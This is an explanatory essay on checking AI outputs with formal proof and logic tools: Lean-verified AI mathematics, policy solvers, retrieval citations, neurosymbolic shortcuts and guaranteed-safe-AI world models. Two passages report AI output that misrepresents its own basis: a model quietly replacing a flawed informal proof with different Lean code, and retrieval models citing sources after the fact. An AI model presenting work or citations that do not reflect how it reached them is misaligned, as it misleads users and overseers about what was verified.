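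The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. If a language model fails thousands of times before producing a proof that passes, that proof is as good as a mathematician's. A Lean proof can still use `sorry` to fill a gap without proving anything, or rely on extra axioms that nobody has justified, but software can search for both. When OpenAI released proofs of ten old problems in August 2026, Quartz reported that the code contained no `sorry`.

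### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

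A reader needs to know how many problems a model tried, unless its results come with Lean proofs. Suppose a model working without Lean attempts 4,000 problems, solves 300, and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700. That makes 74 wrong proofs, or about a fifth of its apparent successes.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but Infobae says he is worried about the ones nobody has checked in Lean.

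### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A valid Lean proof may establish something other than what people wanted to know. Suppose a lender wants to prove that no customer's balance (the amount owed minus the amount paid) is ever negative. A programmer represents both amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean then accepts a one-line proof, because it defines subtraction on natural numbers so that the result is never below 0, which makes 3 − 5 equal 0. But a customer who has paid €5 on a debt of €3 has a balance of −€2.

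The kernel can't detect this mistake, because the formal statement is true. The error is in the translation from ordinary language, so someone who understands both versions has to compare them.

Experts can disagree about such a comparison. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which means that the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces have a sound mathematical basis. This is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI convened five outside physicists to assess the result. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they confirmed that the roughly million-line Lean code corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

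Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence. Under the official description of the problem, this form counts only if the proof also establishes certain other properties, and Woit says OpenAI has not established them. He could be right even if every line of the proof is valid, because his objection is to what it proves.

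### Does the written proof match the code?

Even if Lean has checked the right theorem, the written proof that people read may be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the two don't always match.

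For example, one lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs *m* + 5. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on a pressure term by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues show how this can happen with a simple problem: prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof, which factorised the expression as

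```
(x − 1)(x + 1)²
```

The factorisation in the informal argument is wrong. At x = 0 it gives −1, but the original expression gives 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted "their" proof would think the informal argument was sound.

When a model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, the accepted code may not follow the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the code can't follow it and still be accepted. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent experts from checking a particular paper.

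Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean check is therefore good evidence for the theorem, but mathematicians have to test separately whether the written proof faithfully explains the Lean code, as with any explanation of a computer's answer.

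### Seventeen million lines

In November 2026, mathematicians had to check whether a proof too long for anyone to read established the right theorem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude's help. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a function closely connected to the prime numbers equals zero. The proof has 17 million lines and would take 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day.

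The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the reviewers' method. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in number theory had examined. The reviewers copied this statement into a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

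Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two of the checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, reports that some repeat checks were still running on 22 November, including one of the full proof by Lean's standard kernel. None of the completed checks had found an error.

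This is about as strong as evidence for an AI system's answer gets, and it didn't require anyone to understand Claude's weights. But people still understood very little about why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge himself said he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

### Checking a chatbot against a policy

Some of the answers a company's chatbot gives should follow from written rules. Amazon sells a feature called Automated Reasoning checks for these cases. A company supplies a policy document, and a language model turns it into logical rules that staff can read, test and correct. When the chatbot answers a customer, a language model translates the conversation into the same logic. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then checks the answer against the rules.

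Take the lender's policy again, which approves only applicants with a job and no debts.

| Chatbot's answer | Facts after translation | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|
| "You have a job and no debts, so you qualify." | Employed; not in debt | Valid, because the policy guarantees it |
| "You have a job, so you qualify." | Employed | Undecided, because it depends on whether she has debts |
| "You have a job and a debt, and you qualify." | Employed; in debt | Invalid, because it contradicts the policy |

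The results depend on the accuracy of the translations in the middle column. If an applicant writes that she has a job offer for March and the model translates this as "employed", the solver may certify a wrong answer. This mistake is easier to find than one inside a neural network because anyone can read the translation, but staff are unlikely to read the translation of every conversation. Amazon's system can translate the same text several times and withhold a verdict if the versions don't match. That should catch occasional errors, but not a misreading repeated across the translations.

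Amazon advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy. This is the company's own figure and a maximum, so accuracy on a typical policy may be lower. In a 2025 paper, Amazon researchers reported soundness above 99%, meaning their method almost never certified an answer that didn't follow from the policy. A system can achieve high soundness by certifying very few answers. If 800 of 1,000 answers are correct and the system certifies 200, one of them wrongly, then 99.5% of its certificates are correct but 601 correct answers remain uncertified.

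University researchers have tested the general approach, though not Amazon's product. In *Logic-LM* (2023), Pan and colleagues had language models translate five sets of logic problems into symbolic form for solvers. Accuracy was on average 18.4% higher, in relative terms, than with chain-of-thought reasoning. The researchers were testing their own method, and the models they used are now old. Logic problems also state all their premises, so they are probably easier to translate than a customer's message.

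### Does the source support the answer?

Many systems use retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and adding the most relevant passages to the language model's prompt. People can read these passages, look up their sources and replace any that are outdated. Finding out what the search missed is harder, because the search often ranks passages by comparing long lists of numbers from a neural network. A knowledge graph can give a more exact source, such as the single link "Arden, registered office, Sweden", but a language model may still choose the wrong link or misreport it.

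Early tests found that citations often did not support the answers they were attached to. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford had people check answers from four search engines that used language models. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

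Some legal research companies had claimed that retrieval eliminated or avoided invented answers. But another Stanford team, in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), put about 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which gave false or wrongly sourced answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do much better, so a law firm would need to test the one it plans to buy.

A cited page can also support an answer that the model didn't get from it. Suppose a model says that Arden is based in Sweden and cites a page from the company register. To check whether the answer came from that page, a tester can change "Sweden" to "Norway" on it and ask again. If the answer changes to Norway, the model is using the page. If the answer is still Sweden, it probably came from the model's weights or another document. Deleting the page is less informative, because a model that still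 answers Sweden might have used the page the first time and its weights the second.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat and colleagues, 2024) reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. The models seemed to have produced an answer first and then found a document to match it. A reader who only wants to know whether Arden is in Sweden can still check the citation. The problem matters more to the company that runs the system, because when Arden moves again, updating the register page may not change the answer.

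### A rule that works with the wrong concepts

Some systems use a neural network to recognise things in an image and then apply written rules to what it recognises. Marconato and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The network learns from pictures labelled "stop" or "go", with no labels for the pedestrians or lights.

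Suppose the network swaps the two concepts, labeling every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian.

| What is on the road | What the network reports | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Yes |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Yes |
| Both | Both | Stop | Yes |
| Neither | Neither | Go | Yes |

The car makes the right decision every time. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help, because the swapped concepts would fit those too. This is a reasoning shortcut, which *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) defines as a way of getting high accuracy in training by predicting the wrong concepts.

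A swap is only one possible shortcut. In each of the three situations where the car should stop, the network could report a pedestrian, a red light or both, and the rule would still give the right decision. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every decision right, and the network reports the road correctly in only one of them.

The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the network in an ambulance and adding a rule that lets the ambulance ignore red lights in an emergency. A pedestrian steps into the road at a green light. The network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. The derivation is short, readable and valid, but its first premise is false. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) identifies this as a failure of symbol grounding.

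One remedy is to label some of the concepts. If people label a picture of a pedestrian at a green light as "pedestrian, no red light", and the network applies this to all such pictures, 9 of the 27 possibilities remain. Training on both the ordinary rule and the emergency rule, under which the ambulance has to stop for pedestrians but not for red lights, leaves only 4 possibilities, even without labels. All 4 identify pedestrians correctly and differ only in whether the network reports a red light when a pedestrian is present, which never affects the decision.

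Readable rules can make such faults easy to overlook. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker reviewed papers from 2021 and 2022 that used neurosymbolic methods to make AI more trustworthy. All but two focused on interpretability, which, according to the review, researchers generally assess for themselves. A better test for the car would show it pedestrians without red lights and red lights without pedestrians, and check what the network reports as well as whether the car stops.

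### AlphaGo's search

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, combined explicit search with trained neural networks. The rules of Go determined which moves were legal. One network suggested promising moves, and the program explored the positions they led to. It couldn't follow every line of play to the end, so it rated a position by averaging a second network's estimate of who would win with the result of a quick simulated game.

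People could read much of this search, because the program could list the continuations it had explored for any move, how often it had explored each one and how it had rated them. But the ratings depended heavily on a network whose output included no reasons. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that AlphaGo made a mistake in the fourth game when it replied to Lee's brilliant 78th move. The program put its chances of winning at about 70% at the time, and its estimate didn't collapse until around move 87. A record of the search would show the 70%, but not why the network had rated the position too highly.

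This didn't make AlphaGo unreliable at Go, where anyone could see whether it won. But in a field without clear wins and losses, a readable search could make poor judgements seem credible.

### Guarantees from a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose using formal checks for AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal has three parts:

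- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is accurate. The proof may put a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

Take an insulin pump controlled by a neural network. The world model says that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood glucose by between 1 and 3 mmol/L. The specification says that glucose must never fall below 4. If the patient's level is 10, the verifier can allow up to two units, because the lowest possible result is

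```
10 − (2 × 3) = 4
```

The verifier would block a dose of three units even if the network had a billion weights and no readable reasons. A doctor can also see the assumption that matters, the range from 1 to 3, and argue about it.

The main objection is that a proof doesn't show whether the world model is true. The proof here relies on an empirical figure for how much each unit of insulin lowers glucose, and that figure can be wrong even when everything else in the proof is correct. If the patient has been exercising and each unit actually lowers glucose by 4, two units will bring it down to 2, which is dangerously low.

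Supporters can respond by making the model more cautious. If the range is 1 to 6, the verifier allows only one unit, which keeps the exercising patient safe. But the glucose of a patient who responds weakly will fall only from 10 to 9, which may leave them undertreated. The pump could also compare its predictions with measured glucose and stop when they diverge. That helps if there is time to act, though stopping the pump doesn't remove the insulin already in the body.

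These problems are manageable for a pump, because doctors know a lot about insulin and can state the danger as a number. Verifying that a general-purpose AI system won't seriously harm anyone would be far harder. The specification would have to define harm, and the world model would have to cover how people, companies and governments might react to what the system does. Writing all this by hand would be a larger task than building Cyc. A world model learned from data might be as hard to understand as the system it was supposed to make safe.

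Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help build the world models, with people reviewing the results. The reviewers would then have the problem Cherniak described in 1988, since each statement might look reasonable while nobody could vouch for the whole. Lean's reviewers avoided this problem with the Riemann hypothesis because they needed to understand only a short statement and its definitions, and could leave the 17 million lines to a computer. Reviewers of a world model can't do the same because no short statement describes how the world works.
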